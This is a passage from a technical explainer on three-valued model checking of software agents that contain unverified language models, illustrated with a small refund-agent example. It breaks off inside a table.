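# Three-valued model checking for systems containing unverified learned components

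## What is model checking, and what changes when part of the system cannot be modelled?

Model checking determines by exhaustive search whether a system has a stated property. An engineer describes the system as a finite graph and the property as a formula, and a program called a model checker checks whether the graph satisfies the formula. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States, and Joseph Sifakis in France, developed the method independently in the early 1980s. In their Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking*, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) recall that verifying a program had until then mostly meant proving it correct by hand, and that even a short program could need a long proof. Engineers now routinely use model checkers on chips, communication protocols and device drivers.

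All of this requires someone to write down the graph. That is fairly easy for a circuit and harder for a C program, and nobody knows how to do it usefully for a large neural network. Many software agents now use such a network, a language model, to pick the next action, and ordinary code to carry it out. The network is a *learned component*, a part whose behaviour nobody has verified, and the code around it is the *orchestration code*. How much can a checker still establish about the whole system when it has a graph for the code but not for the network?

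### States, steps and formulas

A simple model of a cash machine has four states: *idle*, *card* (a card is in the slot), *pin* (the customer has typed the right PIN) and *cash* (the notes are out). The possible steps, or transitions, are idle → card, card → pin, pin → cash and cash → idle, plus card → card for a mistyped PIN. Each state has labels, which are the basic facts that are true in that state. Here, each state has one label, with the same name as the state.

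Formally, a state graph, also known as a Kripke structure, is a triple $M = (S, R, L)$, where $S$ is a finite set of states, $R$ is a relation that holds the transitions, and $L$ is a labelling that gives each state its basic facts. Every state must have at least one outgoing transition, possibly to itself, so every path through the graph goes on for ever.

Properties of such a graph concern order and time, and temporal logic supplies four operators for them. Each describes a path $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$

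| Operator | Reading | Holds on the path when |
|---|---|---|
| $X\,f$ | next | $f$ holds at $s_1$ |
| $F\,f$ | eventually | $f$ holds at some state, possibly $s_0$ itself |
| $G\,f$ | always | $f$ holds at every state |
| $f\ U\ g$ | until | $g$ holds at some state, and $f$ holds at every state before it |

The letters $A$ ("on all paths from here") and $E$ ("on some path from here") turn a claim about one path into a claim about a state. $AF\,\mathit{cash}$ means that a payout is inevitable, while $EF\,\mathit{cash}$ means only that it is possible. The rule "no cash before a correct PIN" becomes $\neg E[\neg \mathit{pin}\ U\ \mathit{cash}]$, meaning that no path reaches the cash without a correct PIN first. Formulas that always pair $A$ or $E$ with one of the four operators belong to computation tree logic (CTL). In the main alternative, linear temporal logic (LTL), formulas omit both letters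 and are interpreted as if $A$ stood in front.

A model checker evaluates a formula by growing sets of states. For $EF\,\mathit{cash}$, it begins with the states where *cash* is true, adds every state that has a transition into the set, and repeats until it finds no new states. Here it starts with *cash*, then adds *pin*, *card* and *idle* in turn. The initial state, *idle*, is in the final set, so the formula is true. For CTL, the running time is proportional to the size of the graph times the length of the formula. Formulas are short, so in practice the running time depends mostly on the size of the graph.

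When a property that should hold on all paths fails, the checker can usually also produce a counterexample, a path that breaks it. $AF\,\mathit{cash}$ fails on this machine because, unlike a real one, it lets a customer mistype the PIN forever. The counterexample is the path from *idle* to *card* followed by the loop *card* → *card*. For a property that only has to hold on some path, such as $EF\,\mathit{cash}$, a true answer comes with a witness, a path that satisfies it. Here the witness is *idle*, *card*, *pin*, *cash*. According to Clarke and colleagues, some people use model checkers for the counterexamples alone.

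### Safety and liveness

The PIN rule and the promise of an eventual payout fail in different ways. A *safety* property requires that nothing bad ever happens, and a *liveness* property that something good eventually does. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. If a run violates a safety property, there is an identifiable point at which the damage is done, and no continuation from that point can repair it. Liveness is the reverse: every finite run, however badly it has gone so far, still has some continuation that satisfies the property. In symbols, with $\sigma$ for a complete infinite run, $\sigma_i$ for its first $i$ states, $\alpha$ for any finite run and $\beta$ for an infinite continuation:

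- Safety: if $\sigma \not\models P$, then for some $i$, every $\beta$ gives $\sigma_i\beta \not\models P$.
- Liveness: for every $\alpha$ there is a $\beta$ with $\alpha\beta \models P$.

A finite path is enough to show a safety violation. A counterexample to a liveness property must be an infinite path, which the checker can present in a finite graph as a path that ends in a cycle. Because the log of a running machine is always finite, it can show that the machine has violated a safety property but never that it has violated a liveness property.

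Rules about the order of events are safety properties. Alpern and Schneider give the example of first-come-first-served, where the bad thing is serving a request ahead of an older one. "Until" combines safety and liveness, because $f\ U\ g$ requires $f$ to hold until $g$ does and also requires $g$ to hold eventually. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property of runs is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

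The scheme does not cover claims such as $EF\,\mathit{cash}$, which concern the set of possible runs as a whole rather than any single run and cannot be expressed in LTL.

### Why a language model resists being written out

A language model is, in principle, a finite graph. It takes a context of at most $K$ tokens (words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of $T$) and computes a probability for each possible next token. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) treats every possible context as a state and every appended token as a transition, which gives about $T^K$ states. For GPT-3, a 2020 model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and a context window of 2,048, the paper reports around $10^{9632}$ transitions of non-zero probability. The exponent grows in proportion to the window, and newer models have much longer windows.

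Most of those contexts are gibberish. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) puts the number of plausible contexts closer to $T b^{K-1}$, where $b$ is the much smaller number of tokens that can sensibly come next. With $b = 10$, a window of GPT-3's size still leaves about $10^{2051}$ contexts, and a verifier must still account for the gibberish, because an attacker can type it.

Clarke and colleagues describe symbolic model-checking methods that have handled systems with more than $10^{120}$ states by storing large sets of states as compact formulas instead of listing them. These methods rely on regularities in circuits and protocols, and nobody has found comparable regularity in a large transformer, the type of network behind current language models. In an attempt to find some, *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) shows how to approximate a single-layer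 transformer by a weighted automaton, a finite graph with a number on each transition. The procedure first fills in a table with a row for every text up to a chosen length. With a vocabulary of 50,000, texts of up to three tokens need more than $10^{14}$ rows, and the method has not yet been run on a real-world transformer.

The other option is to keep only the likely part of the graph. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) do this in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*. Starting from the words "The player won because", they followed the text for five more tokens. At each step they kept the likeliest tokens until these covered 80 per cent of the probability, up to a maximum of fifteen tokens. For Mistral-7B, a small model by current standards, this produced a graph of about 255,000 states that took some thirteen hours to build and check. The discarded continuations go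 into end states about which the checker establishes nothing. Keeping 80 per cent at each of five steps retains only about a third of the total probability, and less where the fifteen-token limit is reached first. The method therefore measures typical behaviour over a very short stretch of text, and cannot show that something never happens.

Even a complete state graph of a language model might not be very useful. The last stage of a standard language model gives every token a probability above zero, so any token can follow any context unless the sampling procedure cuts off the unlikely ones. A plain state graph records only whether a transition is possible. Without such a cutoff, the graph would therefore contain every transition that the vocabulary allows, regardless of the model's weights.

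A checker also needs labels that record the states at which a statement such as "this message contains personal data" is true, and no one has written a formal definition of that statement for arbitrary English text. Language models also don't come with a specification of what they should do on each input. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), identifies specification as the bottleneck in verifying agents. On one benchmark, where language models translated plain-language planning tasks into a formal planning language, more than 96 per cent of the translations were grammatical, but only between 24.8 and 34.2 per cent had the right meaning.

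*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) points out that proof checkers cannot detect a mistake in the specification itself, and the same is true of model checkers. The PIN rule above contains such a mistake. It constrains only the first payout after the machine starts up, so a machine that asked only the first customer for a PIN would pass.

These difficulties do not affect the orchestration code. Popular agent frameworks such as LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK already have programmers lay out the agent as a graph of steps. Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026) built a tool, *Agentproof*, that extracts this graph automatically and checks it. To check whether an agent can reach a sensitive tool without human approval, Agentproof deletes the human-approval nodes and searches for a path that still reaches the tool. If it finds one, it prints it. All its checks together take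 less than a second on graphs of up to 5,000 nodes. Agentproof does not check the content of the language model's output, which Xavier and colleagues leave out of scope, so it can show that a path to a payment exists, but not whether a message is truthful.

### A refund agent

A small invented agent has both kinds of part in it. It handles refund requests for a shop, and it has five states:

- $r$: a customer's request has come in
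- $m$: the language model picks an action
- $h$: a human has approved the refund
- $p$: the shop has paid the refund
- $c$: the case is closed

Fixed code provides the transitions r → m, h → p, p → c and c → c, which keeps a closed case closed. At $m$ the language model may request more details from the customer and run again (m → m), send the case for review (m → h), pay at once (m → p) or close the case (m → c). The graph leaves out reviewers who refuse, to keep it small.

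Each state's letter also stands for a basic fact that is true only at that state. Another fact, $o$ ("the code opens the record"), is true only at $r$, because the code opens the customer's record as soon as a request arrives. No identity check has taken place by then, so $i$ ("an identity check has taken place") is false at $r$. The last fact, $d$, is "the closing message contains personal data". The language model writes that message, and the value of $d$ at $c$ is unknown.

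The shop would like to know six things about this agent.

| | Property | Formula | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | No payment without prior approval | $\neg E[\neg h\ U\ p]$ | safety |
| P2 | Every case is eventually closed | $AF\,c$ | liveness |
| P3 | Payment can be reached | $EF\,p$ | possibility |
| P4 | The model is consulted before any payment | $\neg E[\neg m\ U\ p]$ | safety |
| P5 | No record is opened before an identity check | $AG(o \Rightarrow i)$ | safety |
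| P6 | No closing message contains personal data | $AG(c \Rightarrow \neg d)$ | safety |

It is easy to write the wrong formula for P1. The one in the table rules out only paths where payment comes before approval. The more obvious $A[\neg p\ U\ h]$, "no payment until approval", also requires that approval eventually arrive, so it would count a case that the model closes without paying anybody as a violation.

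An ordinary model checker requires every transition and label to be settled before it can start, but nobody can settle four of the transitions and one of the labels in this graph. A three-valued checker accepts the graph as it stands and can return "true", "false" or "unknown". It should not return "unknown" for all six properties, because the fixed code already decides some of them. Tracing the arrows for P1 and P4, which differ by a single letter, can help show which properties depend on what the language model does.

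## How can a checker answer "unknown" and still be right when it answers "true" or "false"?

P4 of the refund agent is easy to settle by eye. The only arrow out of $r$ leads to $m$, so the agent consults the language model before it pays anybody, whatever happens later. But the answer for P1 depends on whether the model ever takes the step m → p. A three-valued checker has to do this kind of reasoning mechanically, for any graph and any formula, and must never return a "true" or "false" that more information could overturn.

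Bruns and Godefroid (1999), in *Model Checking Partial State Spaces with 3-Valued Temporal Logics*, developed a way to do this for a different problem, state graphs too big to explore completely. If a checker explores one part of a graph and treats the rest as absent, it can wrongly answer "true" when the missing part contains a bad state, or "false" when it contains a good state that the system needs to reach. Checking only properties of the form "every reachable state satisfies $p$" ensures that any violation found is real, but it excludes most of the properties people care about and never yields a "true". Bruns and Godefroid instead marked the gaps in the graph and gave formulas a third value, "unknown".

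### Kleene's three values

The third value comes from the logician Stephen Kleene. In his logic a statement is true, false or unknown, in the order

$$\text{false} < \text{unknown} < \text{true}.$$

"And" takes the smaller of two values and "or" takes the larger. "Not" swaps true with false and leaves unknown alone. Since $a$ and $b$ can change places without affecting the result, six rows cover every case:

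| $a$ | $b$ | $a$ and $b$ | $a$ or $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | unknown | unknown | true |
| true | false | false | true |
| unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| unknown | false | false | unknown |
| false | false | false | false |

"False and unknown" is false because it would be false whether the unknown part turned out to be true or false. Likewise, "true or unknown" is true whatever the unknown part turns out to be. The value of "true and unknown" depends on the unknown part, so it is unknown.

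Fitting points out in *Kleene's Three Valued Logics and Their Children* that Kleene meant "undetermined" by his third value, not "probability one half". Fitting also describes a more cautious logic of Kleene's, in which any unknown input makes the whole result unknown. The programming language Lisp falls between that logic and the one in the table. It evaluates from left to right, so "false and unknown" is false but "unknown and false" is unknown. Of the three, the logic in the table gives a definite answer most often, and Bruns and Godefroid use it.

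### Graphs with unknown labels

A *partial Kripke structure* is a state graph whose labels can be true, unknown or false. It is a triple $M = (S, R, L)$, where $S$ and $R$ are as before and $L$ assigns one of these three values to every pair of a state and a basic fact. An ordinary state graph is the special case with no unknown labels. A partial Kripke structure can represent uncertainty about which basic facts are true at a state, but not about which transitions exist.

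Dantas and colleagues give *authenticated*, *pii_exposed* (personal data has leaked) and *budget_exceeded* as examples of useful labels for software agents. Orchestration code can normally determine whether a user has logged in and how much money the agent has spent. But whether a message exposes personal data depends on what the language model wrote, so *pii_exposed* is a natural candidate for "unknown".

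Write $[s \models f]$ for the value of the formula $f$ at the state $s$. A checker computes it from the values of the formula's parts:

| Formula | Value |
|---|---|
| basic fact $p$ | $L(s, p)$ |
| $\neg f$ | $[s \models f]$ with true and false swapped |
| $f \wedge g$ | $\min([s \models f],\ [s \models g])$ |
| $EX\,f$ (some next state) | the largest $[t \models f]$ over all steps $s \to t$ |
| $AX\,f$ (every next state) | the smallest $[t \models f]$ over all steps $s \to t$ |
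| $f\ U\ g$, on a path $s_0, s_1, \dots$ | $\max_{k \ge 0}\ \min([s_0 \models f], \dots, [s_{k-1} \models f],\ [s_k \models g])$ |
| $E[f\ U\ g]$ (some path) | the largest value of $f\ U\ g$ over all paths from $s$ |
| $A[f\ U\ g]$ (every path) | the smallest value of $f\ U\ g$ over all paths from $s$ |

"Some" is a long "or" and "every" is a long "and", so they reduce to maximum and minimum respectively. In the clause for "until", each $k$ is one way the formula could come true, with $g$ holding at $s_k$ and $f$ holding at every state before it. The minimum gives the value of each way, and the maximum takes the largest of these values. "Eventually" is a special case of "until". The value of $F\,g$ on a path is the largest value that $g$ takes along it, and the value of $G\,f$ is the smallest value that $f$ takes.

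Bruns and Godefroid give a small example that shows why "until" needs some care. A graph has only one path, and two formulas $f_1$ and $f_2$ have these values at its first three states:

| | $s_0$ | $s_1$ | $s_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | true | true | unknown |
| $f_2$ | unknown | false | true |

To find the value of $A[f_1\ U\ f_2]$ at $s_0$, take each $k$ in turn.

- $k = 0$: the value of $f_2$ at $s_0$, which is unknown.
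- $k = 1$: $\min(\text{true}, \text{false})$, which is false.
- $k = 2$: $\min(\text{true}, \text{true}, \text{true})$, which is true.

The largest of these is true, so the verdict is true even though $f_2$ is unknown at $s_0$. If $f_2$ holds at $s_0$, the "until" holds immediately. If it doesn't, the "until" still holds, because $f_1$ is true at $s_0$ and $s_1$ and $f_2$ is true at $s_2$. The unknown value of $f_1$ at $s_2$ doesn't affect the verdict, because $f_1$ only has to hold before that point.

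If we change one entry, making $f_1$ unknown at $s_1$, the value for $k = 2$ becomes $\min(\text{true}, \text{unknown}, \text{true})$, which is unknown. Every later $k$ also includes $f_1$ at $s_1$, so none of their values can be true, and the verdict is unknown. This is correct because the formula is true if $f_2$ holds at $s_0$, and false if $f_2$ fails at $s_0$ and $f_1$ fails at $s_1$.

An ordinary checker can stop at the first state where $f_2$ holds. If a three-valued checker finds that $f_2$ is unknown at a state, it has to continue along the path, because a later state may still determine whether the formula is true or false.

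### More true and better known

The *truth order*, false < unknown < true, ranks values by how true they are. The *information order* ranks them by how much one knows, so unknown is below both true and false, and neither of those is above the other. *Kleene's Logic, Generalized* (Fitting, 1991) draws both orders in one diagram, with truth on one axis and knowledge on the other. The checker uses the truth order to calculate verdicts, and the information order describes how those verdicts can change when somebody learns more.

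The truth order and the information order are easy to mix up. Menghi, Rizzi and Bernasconi (2018), in *Integrating Topological Proofs with Model Checking to Instrument Iterative Design*, call the truth order, false < unknown < true, the "information ordering" and explain that unknown "provides more information" than false. It provides less, because false is a settled answer. Their calculations are still right because they use this order for minimum and maximum, which require the truth order. The notation can also confuse readers, because Menghi and colleagues write ⊥ for false, while Bruns and Godefroid write ⊥ for unknown.

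Minimum, maximum and swap all respect the information order. When an input changes from unknown to true or false, an output that is already true or false stays the same, while an unknown output may become true or false. For example, "false and unknown" is false, and it stays false whether the unknown input becomes true or false. According to Fitting, Kleene required this of his connectives and called it regularity; the modern name is monotonicity in information.

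A connective that is true when its input is unknown and false otherwise would break the rule, because its value would change from true to false once the input became known. Three-valued temporal logic has no connectives that break the rule.

### Why a definite verdict survives

Monotonicity deals with single connectives. Bruns and Godefroid also needed to say what it means for one whole graph to contain more information than another. They define a relation called the *completeness preorder*, written $s \preceq t$ and read as "$t$ is at least as complete as $s$". It is the largest relation between states for which $s \preceq t$ guarantees three things:

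1. Every basic fact that is true or false at $s$ has the same value at $t$. Facts that are unknown at $s$ may have any value at $t$.
2. For every step $s \to s'$ there is a step $t \to t'$ with $s' \preceq t'$.
3. For every step $t \to t'$ there is a step $s \to s'$ with $s' \preceq t'$.

"Largest" means that two states are related unless something rules it out, such as conflicting labels in later states or a step with no matching step.

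The main theorem is that $s \preceq t$ holds exactly when, for every formula $f$,

$$[s \models f] \le [t \models f] \quad \text{in the information order.}$$

A formula that is true or false at $s$ therefore has the same value at every more complete $t$, and only unknown verdicts can change. In particular, a true or false verdict holds in every *completion*, a more complete graph with no unknowns. Bruns and Godefroid state the theorem for formulas built from "and", "not" and "next". In the lecture notes *May/Must Abstraction-Based Software Model Checking*, Godefroid (2013) adds that it extends to the mu-calculus, a larger logic that contains both CTL and LTL.

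The proof works outwards from the smallest parts of a formula. For basic facts, the claim is condition 1, and for "and", "or" and "not" it follows from monotonicity. For "next", suppose $EX\,f$ is true at $s$. Then $f$ is true at some successor $s'$ of $s$, and condition 2 gives a matching successor $t'$ of $t$. Since the claim is already proved for $f$, $f$ is true at $t'$, so $EX\,f$ is true at $t$.

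Suppose instead that $EX\,f$ is false at $s$. Then $f$ is false at every successor of $s$, and condition 3 matches every successor of $t$ to one of those. So $f$ is false at every successor of $t$, and $EX\,f$ is false at $t$. Without condition 2, the more complete graph could lack the successor where $f$ is true, and without condition 3 it could have an extra successor where $f$ is true. "Until" works the same way along whole paths, since the two conditions match paths state by state.

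Ordinary two-valued models offer no such guarantee when detail is added. In *The Modal Logic of Abstraction Refinement*, Piribauer and Zschuppe (2026) describe a system where a number $x$ goes up or down by one at each step. To make the graph smaller, they merge several values of $x$ into one state and draw a step between two merged states wherever some real step connects them. The formula $EX\,EX\,EX(x = 0)$, "three steps from now $x$ can be 0", is true in a coarse version of this graph but becomes false when they split the merged states further.

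Merging had joined steps from different runs into a path that no single run could follow, and an ordinary graph cannot mark such steps as doubtful. In general, a "true" carries over from the merged graph to the system only for formulas about all paths, not for those that claim some path exists. Such a graph can prove that a system never does something bad but cannot prove a possibility such as P3.

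The completeness preorder can relate graphs with different numbers of states. Suppose every fact is unknown in a state $s_?$, and its only step leads back to itself. This state is less complete than any state of any graph. When $s_?$ is compared with another state, its unknown labels are consistent with any labels, and steps from either state can be matched by steps from the other, because every state has a successor and $s_?$ is below all of them. When a checker explores only part of a huge graph, Bruns and Godefroid redirect every unexplored step to $s_?$. A definite verdict on the truncated graph then holds for the full graph, even if that graph is infinite.

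### Two ordinary checks

*Generalized Model Checking* (Bruns and Godefroid, 2000) shows how to get the three-valued verdict by running an ordinary model checker at most twice, so three-valued checking doesn't require writing a new one.

1. Replace every unknown label by false and check the formula. This is the pessimistic run, which settles every unknown against the property. If the formula holds anyway, the verdict is true.
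2. Replace every unknown label by true and check again. This is the optimistic run, which settles every unknown in the property's favour. If the formula fails anyway, the verdict is false.
3. If it fails the pessimistic run and passes the optimistic one, the verdict is unknown.

The remaining combination, a pass followed by a failure, cannot occur.

As it stands, the recipe goes wrong for formulas that contain "not". P6, for instance, contains $\neg d$, where $d$ is the unknown fact about personal data in the closing message. If the pessimistic run replaces $d$ by false, then $\neg d$ is true and P6 passes. False is the favourable value for a negated fact, so the checker would declare the message free of personal data without having any information about it.

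The repair has two steps. The first pushes each "not" inwards until it applies to a single basic fact, so that $\neg(f \wedge g)$ becomes $\neg f \vee \neg g$, $\neg AG\,f$ becomes $EF\,\neg f$, and so on. The second gives every basic fact $p$ a companion $\bar p$, whose label is that of $p$ with true and false swapped, and replaces $\neg p$ with $\bar p$ throughout the formula. P6 then reads $AG(\bar c \vee \bar d)$. At $c$, $\bar d is unknown because $d$ is. The pessimistic run sets $\bar d$ to false, so P6 fails if the agent can reach $c$, and the optimistic run sets it to true, so P6 passes.

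During the pessimistic run, both $d$ and $\bar d$ are false at $c$, which is impossible for any real message. This assumption is stricter than any real case, so the run cannot produce a wrong "true", but it can produce an "unknown" that a more precise method would avoid. For example, the formula $d \vee \neg d$ comes out unknown although it is true in every completion.

Fitting's 1991 paper contains a picture that makes it clear why two separate runs are enough. Represent false as the interval $[0,0]$, true as $[1,1]$ and unknown as $[0,1]$. Then, for any two of these intervals,

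$$[a,b] \wedge [c,d] = [\min(a,c),\ \min(b,d)], \qquad [a,b] \vee [c,d] = [\max(a,c),\ \max(b,d)].$$

Negation turns $[a,b]$ into $[1-b,\ 1-a]$, so each new end depends on the opposite old end. Pushing every "not" down to the basic facts confines this swapping to the labels, where it is done before either run starts. The pessimistic run then calculates all the left ends and the optimistic run calculates all the right ends, and neither run uses the other's results.

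Preparing the two graphs and rewriting the formula take time proportional to their size, and the remaining work is two ordinary checks. The 1999 paper had already merged the two runs into a single search that keeps a pair of answers at each state.

Menghi and colleagues built a tool of this kind, TOrPEDO, on top of the model checker NuSMV. It does the optimistic run first, so it finds any definite violation straight away. Their running example is a vacuum-cleaning robot with four states: off, idle, moving and cleaning. The designer has not yet decided whether the robot may draw dust while it is moving.

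TOrPEDO returns "true" for the rule that the robot must be on before it moves. It returns "false" for the rule that a robot which is on and standing still must be drawing dust, and gives a counterexample in which the robot switches on and then idles forever. It returns "unknown" for the rule that the robot draws dust only once it has reached the cleaning site, and gives a *possible* counterexample, a path that breaks the rule only if some of the unknowns take particular values. In this path, the robot goes from off to idle and then moves forever. If the designer specifies that the robot must not draw dust while moving, the rule becomes provable.

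### The refund agent's six verdicts

The refund agent leaves four steps and one label open. Every state needs an outgoing transition, so each completion must keep at least one of the four steps that leave $m$, which gives 15 choices. Each completion also makes $d$ either true or false at $c$, so there are 30 completions on the agent's five states, few enough to go through by hand.

| | Verdict | A completion that satisfies it | A completion that violates it | Satisfied in |
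|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1: no payment without prior approval | unknown | only m → h | any with m → p | 14 of 30 |
| P2: every case is eventually closed | unknown | only m → c | any with m → m | 14 of 30 |
| P3: payment can be reached | unknown | any with m → h | only m → c | 24 of 30 |
| P4: the model is consulted before any payment | true | all of them | none | 30 of 30 |
| P5: no record is opened before an identity check | false | none | all of them | 0 of 30 |
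| P6: no closing message contains personal data | unknown | any with $d$ false at $c$ | m → c, with $d$ true at $c$ | 16 of 30 |

Two completions that disagree are enough to justify "unknown", because any definite answer would be wrong about one of them. For P1, a model that can only send cases for review never causes an unapproved payment, while a model that can pay immediately causes one on the path r, m, p. P2 fails if the model can ask for more details, since nothing stops it from asking forever, but if it can't ask, every case reaches $c$ within a few steps.

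P3 requires that the model can either pay or send a case for review, and a model that closes every case does neither. P6 depends on the unknown label, except when the only step out of $m$ leads back to $m$. In that case, no closing message ever goes out, so P6 is true whatever the value of $d$.

A verdict of "true" or "false" has to hold in every completion. The fixed step $r \to m$ guarantees this for P4. P5 is false in every completion because $o$ is true and $i$ is false at $r$.

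The counts in the last column are not probabilities. P3 holds in 24 of the 30 completions, but that does not mean it is 80 per cent likely to be true. If the shop's instructions lead its model to turn down every request, P3 is false.

Completions can also have more than five states. A model might ask for details on the first visit to $m$ and send the case for review on the second, which requires two copies of $m$ with different outgoing steps. The arguments for P4 and P5 still work, since neither depends on what happens after $m$.

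The shop can therefore replace its language model without checking P4 again. Improving the model will not fix P5, so the shop has to move the identity check in its own code. Both conclusions depend on the graph matching that code. If the code had a shortcut r → p for small refunds that was missing from the graph, the "true" for P4 could not be relied on.

A much cruder graph gives the same six verdicts. It keeps $r$ and $m$ and sends the only step out of $m$ to $s_?$, the state where every fact is unknown. This graph is a partial Kripke structure in the strict sense, so the two-run method applies directly. P4 passes both runs and P5 fails both, because the first two states decide them. The other four properties fail the pessimistic run and pass the optimistic one.

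The property $AG(h \Rightarrow AF\,p)$, "an approved refund is always paid", is true in all 30 completions because the code fixes the step h → p. It is unknown in the crude three-state graph, however, because that graph omits the step. For the checker to answer "true", the model must keep the code's own steps after $m$ and mark only the four steps out of $m$ as uncertain, which unknown labels cannot do directly.

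## How is an opaque component written into a partial model?

The obvious way to draw the refund agent is to give $m$ four ordinary steps, one for each action the language model can choose: m → m, m → h, m → p and m → c. This is a mistake, because an ordinary step in a state graph means that the step exists. The path r, m, p then exists as well, so an ordinary checker returns "true" for P3 (payment can be reached) and "false" for P1 (no payment without prior approval). But the shop's model might close every case at once and never pay anybody. For that model, three of the checker's answers are wrong:

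| | Checker's answer with four ordinary steps | Correct answer for a model that closes every case |
|---|---|---|
| P1: no payment without prior approval | false | true |
| P2: every case is eventually closed | false | true |
| P3: payment can be reached | true | false |

Some answers from this graph are still reliable. Extra steps can only add paths, so a formula about all paths that is true here, such as P4, is true for every model the shop could install. The "false" for P1 is also a useful warning that the code permits an unapproved payment, but it is not a finding about the model.

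Ordinary steps are correct in two situations. In the first, the language model samples from its whole vocabulary, with no cutoff on unlikely tokens, so each of the four actions can occur. In the second, the engineer wants to treat the model's reply as a free input, like a key press. *Input-based Three-Valued Abstraction Refinement* (Onderka and Ratschan, 2024) builds graphs for controllers this way, with a step wherever some input produces one. Tools that replace the model with an unconstrained oracle (a stand-in that may return any reply its interface allows) do much the same. P3 then means that some reply would lead to a payment. This is true of the refund agent, but the shop still doesn't know whether its model ever gives that reply.

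### Unknown labels

The agent enters $c$ whatever its closing message contains, so only the label $d$ (the message contains personal data) is unknown. A partial Kripke structure can express an unknown label directly. It can do the same for other facts about content, such as "the summary is accurate" or "the generated query deletes records".

A partial Kripke structure cannot mark a step as uncertain. In *On The Expressiveness of 3-Valued Models*, Godefroid and Jagadeesan (2003) give a translation that works around this by replacing each state with two copies, a "must" copy and a "may" copy. Steps that certainly exist lead to must copies, and uncertain steps lead to may copies. A new fact $e$, "the step into this state exists", is true at every must copy and unknown at every may copy. The refund agent's five states become ten, of which the agent can reach eight.

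The formula has to change too:

$$AX\,f \ \text{ becomes } \ AX(e \Rightarrow f), \qquad EX\,f \ \text{ becomes } \ EX(e \wedge f).$$

After this rewriting, P3 is correctly unknown, because every path to a payment passes through a may copy, where $e$ is unknown. If the engineer forgets to rewrite the formula, P3 is "true" again.

The translation also breaks the completeness preorder. Suppose the shop learns that the transition $m \to p$ never happens and deletes it. The old graph has a step from $m$ to the may copy of $p$ that the new graph can't match, so the new graph no longer counts as more complete than the old one. Godefroid and Jagadeesan repair this with a translation that adds two states for every possible combination of basic facts. The refund agent has eight basic facts, so it would need 512 extra states, for a total of 522.

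### May and must steps

Kim Larsen and Bent Thomsen introduced a more direct notation, *modal transition systems*, in 1988. It has two kinds of transition. A *must transition* certainly exists, and a *may transition* possibly exists. Every must transition is also a may transition, and a transition that is not a may transition does not exist. Transitions carry the names of actions and states have no labels, so the notation is better suited to describing an agent's tool calls (*ask*, *review*, *pay*, *close*) than facts about text.

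In 2001 Michael Huth, Radha Jagadeesan and David Schmidt added three-valued labels. The result, a *Kripke modal transition system*, is a tuple

$$M = (S, R_{must}, R_{may}, L) \quad \text{with } R_{must} \subseteq R_{may},$$

where $L$ gives each basic fact the value true, false or unknown at each state. A partial Kripke structure is the special case in which the two relations are equal. According to Godefroid and Jagadeesan, this notation is convenient for programs that branch on a condition the analysis cannot evaluate, because both branches can become may steps. Orchestration code that branches on a language model's reply is a program of this kind.

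The rules for "next" now use both relations:

| Formula | True if | False if |
|---|---|---|
| $AX\,f$ | $f$ is true after every may step | $f$ is false after some must step |
| $EX\,f$ | $f$ is true after some must step | $f$ is false after every may step |

In all other cases the value is unknown. *Monotonic Abstraction-Refinement for CTL* (Shoham and Grumberg, 2004) gives the rule for longer formulas. To prove a claim about all paths, the checker examines every path of may steps, but a single path of must steps is enough to refute it. A claim about some path can be proved with a single path of must steps, while refuting it requires checking every path of may steps. As with partial Kripke structures, a verdict of true or false stays the same when information is added.

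For the refund agent, the four fixed steps r → m, h → p, p → c and c → c are must steps. The four steps out of $m$ are may steps only, and $d$ is unknown at $c$. All six verdicts stay the same. P1, for instance, is still unknown because the path r, m, p violates it but includes a may step.

This graph also decides $AG(h \Rightarrow AF\,p)$, "an approved refund is always paid", which is unknown in the crude three-state graph. The formula is true because the only may step out of $h$ leads to $p$.

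#### When a step deserves to be a must step

A must step is a stronger claim than it looks, because one state of the graph usually stands for many real situations. The state $m$ covers every conversation in which the language model has to choose. Shoham and Grumberg's conditions are, in words:

- a may step $s \to s'$ has to be present if *some* real situation in $s$ leads to one in $s'$;
- a must step $s \to s'$ is allowed only if *every* real situation in $s$ leads to one in $s'$.

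Suppose the shop's log contains one case that the model sent for review and the shop then paid. The log proves P3 for this model because it records the path, but it does not justify making m → h a must step. If the engineer did that, the checker would return "true" for $AG(m \Rightarrow EX\,h)$, "the model can send any case for review", based on one conversation.

#### Running the check

The method of two ordinary checks needs an adjustment when the graph has both may and must steps. In the pessimistic run, "all" has to range over may steps and "some" over must steps, and the optimistic run reverses this. Godefroid's lecture notes give a shorter recipe that uses only may steps in the pessimistic run and only must steps in the optimistic run. This works for formulas in which every operator is about all paths, but not for P3. With this recipe, P3 passes the pessimistic run because a may path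 reaches $p$ and fails the optimistic run because no must path does, a combination that should be impossible.

In *Lifting assertion and consistency checkers from single to multiple viewpoints*, Huth and Pradhan store the model as two ordinary graphs, one for mandatory steps and labels and one for possible ones, and switch between them at every "not". "Every next state satisfies $f$" means the same as "it is not the case that some next state fails $f$", so the switch makes "every" range over the possible steps.

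Consider a laptop that certainly has mains power and possibly has a battery and a suspend mode. The property is $AG\,EF\,z$, "from every reachable state, the laptop can reach suspend mode". To prove it, the checker collects every state that possible steps can reach, and looks for a path of mandatory steps from each one to a state where $z$ is certainly true. The proof fails because $z$ is not certainly true in any state. To try to refute the property, the checker collects the states that mandatory steps can reach, and looks for a path of possible steps from each one to a state where $z$ is possibly true. These paths exist, so the refutation also fails and the verdict is unknown.

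### A must step to a set of states

In the encoding above, $m$ has four may steps and no must step, so the graph allows all four to be missing, which would leave the agent stuck. The learned component always picks one of the four, but we don't know which, and may and must steps can't express that.

A *must hyper-transition* can. It leads from one state to a set of states, and it means that every real situation in the first state has a next step into some member of the set. Shoham and Grumberg introduced it into three-valued checking of CTL to stop refinement from losing verdicts. The refund agent needs one such step, drawn alongside the others:

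| Part of the agent | Encoding |
|---|---|
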